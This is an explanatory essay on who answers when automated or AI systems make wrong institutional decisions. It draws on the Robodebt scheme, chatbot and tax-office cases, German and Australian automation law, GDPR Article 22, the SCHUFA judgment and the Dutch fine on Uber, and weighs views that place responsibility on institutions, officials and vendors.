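# Who answers when an AI system acts: delegation, verification and recourse in automated institutional decisions

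## What it means to answer for an automated decision

An automated decision is one that software makes, or largely determines, about a person or an organisation. Public bodies use software to refuse or reclaim benefits, and companies use it to screen job applicants and suspend workers. When such a decision is wrong, somebody has to explain it, correct it and perhaps pay compensation, but there is no agreement on who that should be. For example, a royal commission, an anti-corruption commission and the Federal Court all examined Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme, and reached different conclusions about who was at fault.

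### The Robodebt scheme

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid Australian welfare benefits, wanted to find people it had overpaid because they had earned more than they declared. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight. The tax office had no fortnightly figures, only the total that each employer had reported for a period, often the whole financial year. Justice Jonathan Beach (2026) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the scheme spread that total evenly over the period, a step known as income averaging, and compared the result with the income the person had declared. If the two differed, the person had to explain the difference or owe a debt.

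In a made-up example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this into A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefit, and the software calculates a debt although she owes nothing. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by the writer of an expert report for the royal commission, points out that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

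The department had compared tax data with benefit records for years before this, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient first and, if that did not settle the matter, asking the employer for detailed pay information. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week and left it to recipients to disprove the figure. According to the final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes and quoted at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), people had to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people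 online. Many recipients had moved house or no longer looked at their online accounts, and when they did not respond, the software averaged their annual earnings. Others logged on and correctly confirmed the annual total, without any warning that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

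The Commonwealth, Australia's federal government, unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It paid another A$112 million under a class-action settlement that the court approved in 2021. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government was due to pay them before the end of 2026, some eleven years after the scheme began.

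SBS News (2026), in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include debts that the government cancelled without ever collecting, because the refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.4 billion. Either way, the scheme was a poor bargain, since the government had expected the budget package that contained it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

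### Who authorised it, what anyone checked, and how a person could object

Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her findings are most useful here as answers to three questions that apply to any automated decision: who authorised it, what was checked, and how the person affected could challenge it.

Ministers authorised Robodebt, but their approval did not cover what the software went on to do. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A minute to ministers in February 2015 repeated that the proposal would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it, agreeing that officials should develop the idea and pursue the necessary policy and legislative change. By 3 March the draft proposal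 for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. Cabinet approved the scheme on the basis of that proposal. Below ministerial level, often nobody had decided on a particular debt, because the department had designed the process to run online with as little human involvement as possible.

The department accepted the tax office's figure as enough to raise a debt, without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. It launched the full online system before properly evaluating the pilot and without testing the screens on users. The one outside check was a review in early 2017 by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Social Services supplied new legal advice in favour of averaging and, when the Ombudsman pressed for the 2014 advice, handed it over with an explanation that Holmes found to be untrue. The Ombudsman's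 report of April 2017 accepted that the scheme raised accurate debts on the information available, and ministers and officials then cited the report in response to critics. This check was arguably worse than none, because it made an unlawful scheme appear sound for more than two years.

People who wanted to object could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed federal decisions, but they first had to understand how the debt had arisen, and the debt notices did not explain it. Some people managed it, and in a number of cases tribunal members set the debt aside because averaging alone could not prove what anyone had earned. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal would have put the legal question before a higher level of the tribunal, but the department did not seek one. First-level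 decisions were unpublished, so few people could know about them. It took two Federal Court cases in 2019 to change the government's position. The official report page of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations, including a clear path to review for anyone subject to an automated decision, a plain-language account of how the process works, and a body with the power to audit such systems.

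### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

"Answering for" a decision can mean at least three things, and people arguing about AI systems often switch between them. In a 2007 article, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens set out the most widely used definition of accountability. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or ombudsman. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

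The definition helps because each part can fail separately. In 2017 the Ombudsman was a forum with the right to ask questions, but it received a false explanation. The tribunal heard the evidence and judged it correctly, but each judgement affected only one debt and had no consequences for the people running the scheme.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame. Philosophers usually require that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. It sometimes depends on fault, but under strict liability the claimant does not have to prove fault.

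Robodebt provides an example of each arising separately from the others, beginning with the refunds. The main claim in the class action was for unjust enrichment, which broadly means that someone who has taken money without a legal basis has to give it back, whatever they believed at the time. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that it was bound to lose on this claim. The claim did not depend on whether ministers or senior officials knew that the scheme was unlawful. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the 2021 settlement, saw little evidence that they had actually known, although he thought they should have known that averaging was unreliable.

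The reverse happened to roughly 52,000 people from whom the government demanded money but never collected any. The department had wrongly told them that they owed money, and anyone to blame for the scheme was also to blame for that error. But Murphy concluded that their claims for unjust enrichment could not succeed, because they had lost no money and the government had gained none, and he considered their negligence claims for distress weak. They were free of the debt but got no share of the A$112 million.

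The final stage brought accountability without liability. In *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) announced its findings on the six people Holmes had referred to it, and cleared four of them. It found that Mark Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. Both had to account for their conduct to a forum, which judged them and published its judgement under their names. But the Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions made during the investigation were inadmissible in criminal proceedings, and that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence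 beyond reasonable doubt. The powers that make people explain themselves fully can therefore also make it harder to punish them for what they admit.

Blame can still affect how much money is paid. Evidence from the royal commission allowed the class action's lawyers to add a claim for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that depends on whether officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. The 2026 settlement includes compensation for that claim, and its A$475 million is more than four times the A$112 million of the 2021 settlement. The main change between the two settlements was in what the claimants could show about who knew what.

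### Many hands and the responsibility gap

One reason it was so hard to say who was responsible for Robodebt is older than AI. In a 1996 article, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the "problem of many hands", a term from writing on government, to computing. Large systems are the work of many people, and often of several organisations. Harm may result from how their contributions combine, so that no one person's act looks like the cause and each can point, sometimes sincerely, to somebody else. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s through a combination of software errors, missing hardware safeguards, and poor testing and reporting. Nissenbaum worried that institutions stop looking for who is responsible in such cases. She did not conclude that nobody is,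 and one of her remedies was a clear standard of care for people who build software.

Officials devised Robodebt, lawyers doubted it, ministers approved it, the tax office supplied the data, and private firms collected the debts. People in one department knew about the legal problem from the start, so it is too kind to say that the work was split among too many people for anyone to see the problem. If the anti-corruption commission is right, word of it did not reach Cabinet and the Ombudsman at least partly because particular people misled others. Dividing up the work made the problem easier to hide and the concealment harder to trace afterwards.

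The other answer applies only to machines that learn. In his 2004 article *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew enough about its behaviour and had enough control over it. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may follow rules that no programmer wrote and no operator can foresee. Matthias argued that neither the manufacturer nor the operator then has enough control to be held responsible, and that nobody else does either.

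This argument does not fit Robodebt, which did not learn from data. It divided one number by another, as its designers intended, and lawyers had spotted the error before the first letter went out. The argument applies more strongly to present-day AI systems, whose behaviour comes from training and which can make mistakes their developers did not anticipate.

The usual reply is that the gap comes from a failure to assign duties. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson argued that whether there is a responsibility gap depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. Matthias looks for control over the individual output, but even if nobody had that, somebody chose to use the system, decided which actions it could take without approval, and decided how much testing was enough. Anyone can predict that a system will get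 some tenants or claimants wrong, even if nobody can predict which ones. An institution can give a named person the duty to look for those errors and reverse them, and it is at fault in the ordinary sense if it does not.

This seems right for accountability and liability, both of which people can allocate in advance. It is less complete for blame. If everyone carried out well-designed duties with care and the system still harmed someone in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, there would be someone to explain what happened and, under strict liability, someone to pay, but it is hard to see whom one could fairly blame. This example doesn't show how often such cases occur, and the failures in Robodebt were much more familiar ones.

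### An invented case and six views

A smaller, invented case makes the disagreement easier to see. A housing office pays a tenant a rent subsidy of €600 a month. The office uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems, such as stopping a payment. The vendor that built the agent supplies it to the office. The agent compares payroll data with the office's list of tenants, mistakenly matches someone else's payroll record to the tenant, and suspends the subsidy. A caseworker had approved the batch of cases that included the suspension.

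There are six main views about who should answer for this, or what should happen instead. Some people would hold the deploying institution, here the housing office, responsible because it chose to use the agent and had the power to grant or stop the subsidy. Others want a human official to answer for each decision, which is the idea behind legal rules on human involvement. A third group would hold the vendor responsible, arguing that the company that built the agent was best placed to find and fix the fault. A more technical proposal is that, before the agent acts, the office should sign a delegation record, which is a checkable record of who gave which authority to whom, within what limits and for how long. Some writers would go further and create a legal entity around the agent, with its own assets, that the tenant could sue. Others would have the office restore the tenant's €600 a month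 immediately and decide later who was to blame.

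## The view that the deploying institution should answer

The case for holding the institution responsible starts with the tenant in the invented example, who has a file number at the housing office and knows where to write. The tenant has no contract with the vendor and may never learn its name. The office decided to use the agent, chose which cases it would handle, and saves staff time by using it. The office is also the only party that can restart the €600 monthly payment. If a caseworker had matched the wrong payroll record, the office would clearly have to put it right. It would be odd if the tenant lost that protection because the office had replaced the caseworker with software.

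Another argument for this view concerns incentives. If an institution answered for its staff but not for its software, it could reduce its legal exposure by automating, and it would gain most by automating the decisions its staff most often got wrong. If it answers equally for both, it has a reason to automate only where the software does the job well enough, taking its mistakes into account.

The view requires the law to treat the agent's act as the office's own, which lawyers call attribution. It does not require the institution to be morally to blame or to bear the cost in the end. The office might compensate the tenant and then recover the money from the vendor. The law on attribution is fairly settled for companies but less settled than one might expect for public bodies.

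### Companies

Courts have long treated a machine as the tool of whoever puts it to use. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held that a car park's owner made an offer to drivers through its automatic ticket machine. The owner therefore had a contract with each driver, although no employee had dealt with them.

Attribution is harder when a legal claim depends on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades in which software had sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the trader who gained from them must have known they were a mistake. The court looked at the state of mind of the person who programmed the trader's software. This made sense because the program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same outputs. If a system learned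 its behaviour from data, there may be no programmer whose state of mind would settle the question.

The best-known case about a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied well within the 90 days, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

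Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called it "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

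The decision is better known than its legal weight justifies. A small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a lawyers' mailing list, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as an incremental step from existing law on pre-programmed tools. Attribution was also only part of the case. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers had to find that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy. Air Canada offered no information about what kind of chatbot it was. A company with good records of testing might have had a better answer, even though the chatbot's words would still have counted as the company's own.

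California has since put part of this principle into law with Assembly Bill 316, effective 1 January 2026 (JD Supra, *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*). When someone sues over harm they blame on an AI system, the statute stops anyone who built, changed or used the system from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025). The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

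The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) called the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the forbidden defence. Companies facing claims over AI had relied on other arguments, such as free speech, the federal immunity for online platforms, or the claimant's failure to prove negligence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) also found no example of a defendant succeeding with the defence. Its only example of an attempt was Moffatt, and there it quoted a news report that attributed Rivers's phrase about a separate legal entity to the airline. No published ruling seems to have applied the new section yet.

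TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability by excluding arguments about foreseeability and careful design. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to state explicitly that other defences remain, so the final text does not support the objection. The legislature's analysis gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on a navigation system for self-driving cars. A car using the system meets a road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. The company cannot avoid liability by blaming the system's "decision", but the pedestrian still has to show that the design or testing was inadequate.

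AB 316 therefore stops defendants from blaming the AI, but it does not settle whether the institution or the vendor should answer. Its wording covers both, and each may present evidence of the other's fault. Some claimants already sue the vendor directly, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software for screening job applicants. The state's Senate Appropriations Committee warned that the law could also bring significant costs for state and local agencies that use AI.

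### Public bodies

A company may generally use any tools it likes for the things it is allowed to do. A public official has only the powers that the law gives, and a statute usually gives a power to the holder of a particular office, such as a minister or a commissioner of taxation. If someone else exercises that power without authority, the decision may have no legal effect.

Taken literally, this would bring government to a halt, because no minister can decide thousands of cases in person. The English Court of Appeal dealt with the problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), after a food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an official had made the decision. Lord Greene held that a decision by a responsible official in the department was, constitutionally, the minister's own. The minister had to answer to Parliament for that decision, and also for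 leaving an important matter to somebody too junior.

This reasoning may not extend to software, even though the minister would still be answerable for choosing it, because Greene assumed a responsible official who could weigh up the case. The *Carltona* principle also concerns ministers and their departments, while English local councils work under different rules. The Local Government Act 1972, for instance, lets a council delegate functions to a committee or an officer, and a computer program is neither. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, says in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) that "fundamental legal questions" remain unanswered, including whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to perform a particular statutory function.

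Besides authority to decide, the law may require the decision-maker to use judgement. Under the rule against fettering discretion, an official with a legal power to choose may adopt a general policy but must not apply it blindly. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, and the ministry refused a grant because its policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the ministry had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Software that applies a threshold to everybody, with no way to raise an exception, gives nobody that chance. If the law allowed the housing office to keep paying tenants in hardship, an agent that stopped the subsidy of every tenant above an income limit would probably break the rule, even if its payroll data were perfect.

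In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court considered the more basic question of whether a decision had been made at all. Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including the interest. He paid, and the office then told him that he still owed interest. An official had entered details into a computer system that produced the letter from a template, and had not looked at the letter before it went out. Two of the three judges held that the office had never decided to waive the remaining interest. In their view, a decision required somebody to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it, and nobody had reached the conclusion in the letter.

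Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with technology, because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He was also troubled that an authority could send out what looked like a decision and later deny having made one.

Pintarich and Moffatt each relied on an automated message about money that was wrong. The airline had to compensate Moffatt, but the tax office did not have to honour its letter to Pintarich. The legal questions differed, since Moffatt sued for negligence and Pintarich relied on the exercise of a statutory power. Still, the contrast suggests it is not obvious that institutions answer for their machines. The majority's reasoning in Pintarich could also hurt people whom an automated message harms, because the main Australian statute on judicial review covers decisions, and a government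 lawyer could argue that the message was not one.

Parliaments can solve this problem by legislating that a computer's output counts as an office-holder's decision. For years, Australia's social security law has let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law treats as the department head's own. This settles whose decision it is but not whether it is lawful, so such a provision could not have made Robodebt's income averaging lawful.

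### How far may automation go?

Germany answered this question with a general rule. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act, meaning a binding decision in an individual case, entirely by automatic means. A legal provision must permit it, and the authority must have neither discretion over what to do nor a margin of judgement in applying the legal criteria. Under this rule, an authority may use a machine to calculate a fee from a fixed scale, but not to decide whether a business owner is trustworthy enough to hold a licence.

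German law has separate provisions for tax and social security, where most automated decisions are made. They allow automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and they do not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. An authority that automates must also consider relevant facts that the person has stated and the automatic process would miss. If the housing office were subject to this duty, it would have to consider a tenant's letter explaining that the payroll record belonged to someone else.

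Australia went much further in August 2026. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. On 19 August, Parliament passed a bill to change the scheme, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, an iTnews article published before the vote, reported that the bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum defined these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Germany's general rule reserves the first two for people. The reference to a state of mind looks like a response to *Pintarich*, since it would let legislation make up for the missing mental process.

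The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the power more modestly, as a way to use computers for some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments, with appropriate safeguards and oversight. Software can process a payment without forming a state of mind, so the definition goes well beyond these examples. Future ministers and officials could use the power more broadly than the present ones have described.

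The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) gives the government's reasons for the bill as a whole. The scheme's costs had grown faster than anyone foresaw in 2013, fraud was harming participants, and the agency that runs it lacked the powers to monitor payments of more than A$50 billion a year. The memorandum also promises protections and requirements on how the agency automates decisions. These reasons make a good case for automatic checks on providers' invoices, but a weaker one for automating judgements about what a disabled person needs.

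Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would allow automation where the law ordinarily relies on human judgement and where people's most basic rights were at stake. He wanted much better safeguards against unlawful decisions and thought automated decisions would be harder to review. On 1 July 2026 the House of Representatives added a requirement that the agency's chief executive publish details of certain automated arrangements on its website at least seven days before they start. It also agreed to an independent review that must examine, among other things, the bill's effect on rights of review and appeal. A week's notice lets participants read about a system before it affects them, but publication alone doesn't let them stop or change it. The review may be more useful, though it will come after the agency has had time to build its processes around the new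 power.

### Proposals for a general law

Less than three weeks after the NDIS vote, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would set common rules for automated decisions across the federal government. According to *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), from Chaney's office, agencies would have to tell people when automation had determined an outcome, humans would be able to override the computer, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems. *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, adds that the bill would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgements, with exceptions. This is close to the German rule, although the effect on the NDIS would depend on the exceptions.

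The register addresses a weakness in the claim that the institution is the one party a person can find. People can find the department, but they may not know that software decided their case. iTnews reports that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies legally authorised to use automated decision-making. Only four disclosed using it. Another nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and none published guidelines or policies on its use.

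Chaney's bill is unlikely to pass, because the government is preparing its own framework under the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland. Rowland's spokesperson said consultations were continuing so that the result would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". Chaney answered that the government had already consulted in 2024 and early 2025, and cited her bill as proof that someone could write such legislation. She has a point about the order of events, because Parliament has given one of the country's largest social programmes a broad power to automate before settling the general safeguards.

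The Law Commission of England and Wales has taken on a project on automated decisions by public bodies. It considers a coherent legal framework arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law", because public law developed to hold human officials accountable and judicial review is poorly suited to examining automated decisions. The Commission will first identify the important systems in government and the legal barriers they face, then work with particular departments on solutions. It may recommend a general statute, separate reforms for individual departments, or only a guide to good practice.

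In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, the lawyers Joe Tomlinson and Brendan McGurk expect this to take several years. They write that the government's transparency register already lists more than a hundred automated tools, but very few disputes about such tools have reached a full judgment. In one case that did go to court, the department argued that losing could disrupt a significant part of its operations and cost a great deal. This argument becomes stronger the longer a department relies on a system, which is a good reason to settle the legal questions before deployment.

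New Zealand's Minister of Justice has also asked for a review. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) announced it on 21 April, with work expected to begin around the middle of the year. The Commission's president, Mark Hickford, said that agencies were each working out the legal risks separately, which led to inconsistency and poor practice in some places and excessive caution in others. His reasons are largely about the institution, including the government's exposure to liability and its confidence to invest. Chaney's bill focuses more on the person who receives the decision. A clear law on when agencies may automate decisions would help both agencies and the people affected, but an agency can be certain of its legal position while the person affected still has no practical way to object.

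### What if the institution cannot inspect the system?

Institutions often buy software that they cannot examine. The vendor may treat its methods as trade secrets, and may itself be unable to explain why a trained model produced a particular output. On this argument, it is unfair to hold the housing office responsible for faults in an agent that it could not inspect.

The obvious reply is that the office did not have to buy the agent. A passenger risks their own safety, whereas the office uses the agent on other people, who had no say. Two courts have reasoned in broadly this way. The Houston school district in Texas judged its teachers partly by scores that a private company calculated with secret software, and admitted that it did not verify them. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go ahead. He wrote that where a secret algorithm was incompatible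 with fair procedure, the remedy was to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district might therefore have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. It later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody could verify.

The English Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in *Bridges* (2020), a case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The manufacturer would not reveal details of the software's training data. The judges found this commercially understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who had a legal duty to consider equality and had never tried to satisfy themselves that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The Public Law Project (2021), a British legal charity, lists this duty among the existing grounds for challenging automated government decisions, along with privacy, data protection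 and systemic unfairness.

An institution can also learn a lot without seeing the code. The housing office could run the agent on 2,000 old cases whose right answers it already knows. If the agent wrongly suspends the subsidy in 20 of them, the office can expect about one such error per hundred similar cases, and can decide whether that is acceptable and how it will find the people affected. The office must repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model, so the contract has to require notice of updates. The test would not reveal why the agent made a mistake, but the office can restore a tenant's subsidy without knowing that. Robodebt also shows that an institution able to inspect a system may still fail to act on what its staff find.

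The reply is weaker when the organisation using a system did not choose it. In November 2025 Australia made an assessment tool for aged care mandatory. Human assessors collect information about an older person, and the tool sets the level of funding. According to iTnews, assessors could not override the tool, and the department had received 834 requests for internal review of the resulting decisions by the time of a Senate inquiry. An assessor's employer could hardly have refused to use it. The department that imposed the tool is responsible here, which suggests that responsibility should follow the power to choose and change the system, even when the decision letter carries another organisation's name. A small council with only two vendors to choose from is in a more difficult position. It can still decline to automate, but that may mean keeping a slow manual process that also produces errors.

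Even where the institution chose the system freely, it pays with its shareholders' or taxpayers' money, and the people who made the choice may lose nothing. The Australian public paid for both Robodebt settlements. Making the institution liable gives the tenant someone to claim against, but it does not ensure that anyone in the housing office will check the next batch of suspensions carefully.

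## The view that a human official should answer for each decision

Requiring a named official to decide each case is one way to get somebody in the housing office to check. The agent could still compare the payroll data and recommend a suspension, but a caseworker would decide whether to stop the tenant's subsidy and would answer for the result.

The case for this view often starts with unforeseen circumstances. Suppose a tenant's pay triples in one month because her employer has paid wages it owed her from earlier in the year. A rule written for ordinary wages treats this as a rise in income, whereas a caseworker who reads her letter explaining the payment can see that it is back pay. This argument is weaker than it was a few years ago, because a current language model could also read the letter and allow for the back pay. It still applies to software that follows a fixed rule, and to a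 model that never receives the letter.

Other arguments for the view do not depend on whether officials decide better than software. An official who signs a refusal may have to defend it to the tenant, a manager or a court, which is a reason to look at the file properly. Software can produce a list of reasons, but nobody has to defend them. A tenant can also fairly blame a careless official, while blaming a program makes no sense. A rule that a person must decide each case is an attempt to close the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

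The idea entered the law long before present-day AI. According to Luís Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a French law of 1978 barred court decisions that assessed a person's behaviour solely by automated processing, and a European directive of 1995 extended the principle to other decisions. Its present form is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018.

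### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The leading interpretation comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the article applies only if three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

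The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculation's result. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contractual position, such as the loss of a benefit, so suspending the tenant's subsidy would qualify. The regulation's preamble lists recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit as examples of similarly significant effects. The rule protects only individuals, so a small company that lost a licence because of the same software could not rely on it.

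If the three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The CJEU held that Article 22, although worded as a right, is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the affected person does not object. An organisation may still let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Germany's provisions on automated tax decisions are an example of an authorising law. An organisation may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

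An organisation that relies on the exception for contracts or consent must still provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include the same rights.

Article 22 therefore requires less than the view that an official should answer for each decision. Where an exception applies, software may decide, and a human may have to look at the case only if the affected person asks. If a statute with adequate safeguards allowed it, the housing office could stop the €600 a month first and have a caseworker look at the case only afterwards.

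### Why a token review does not count

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement took a decision outside it, an organisation could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve" on whatever the software proposed. The tenant would then be worse off than under an openly automated system, because she would lose the safeguards that come with the exceptions and still nobody would have considered her case.

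European regulators rejected this reading before the GDPR took effect, in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added.

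The Dutch data protection authority went slightly further in draft guidance in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article on a marketing news site, the draft requires reviewers to have the authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when a case calls for it. A reviewer who never overrules the software might therefore fail the test. But a low rate of overruling does not prove much by itself, since reviewers would also rarely need to overrule very accurate software.

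### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case concerned a decision divided between two organisations. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. The company gave her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which put the question to the CJEU.

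The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Without this reading, it saw a risk of a gap in legal protection, because the scoring company could say it had decided nothing and the bank generally lacked the information to explain the score. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid one.

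After this judgment, a scoring company can no longer rely on the fact that a loan officer signs the refusal. If the officer follows the score almost every time, the score has in effect decided the application. The court did not say how often the officer must follow the score for this to be true. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below its cut-off clearly draws strongly on the score, and one that refuses 55 probably does not, but many cases in between are unclear. The scoring company's legal position also depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not know.

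The agent's payroll matches at the housing office resemble these scores in some ways. If caseworkers suspend the subsidy in nearly every case the agent flags, a tenant could argue that the match was the decision, even though a caseworker approved the batch. The duties would normally still fall on the office, because Article 22 binds the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The vendor's agent works on the office's behalf, whereas SCHUFA scored people for its own business.

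### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far in a case about Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case, which covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them for persistently low ratings. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the practices.

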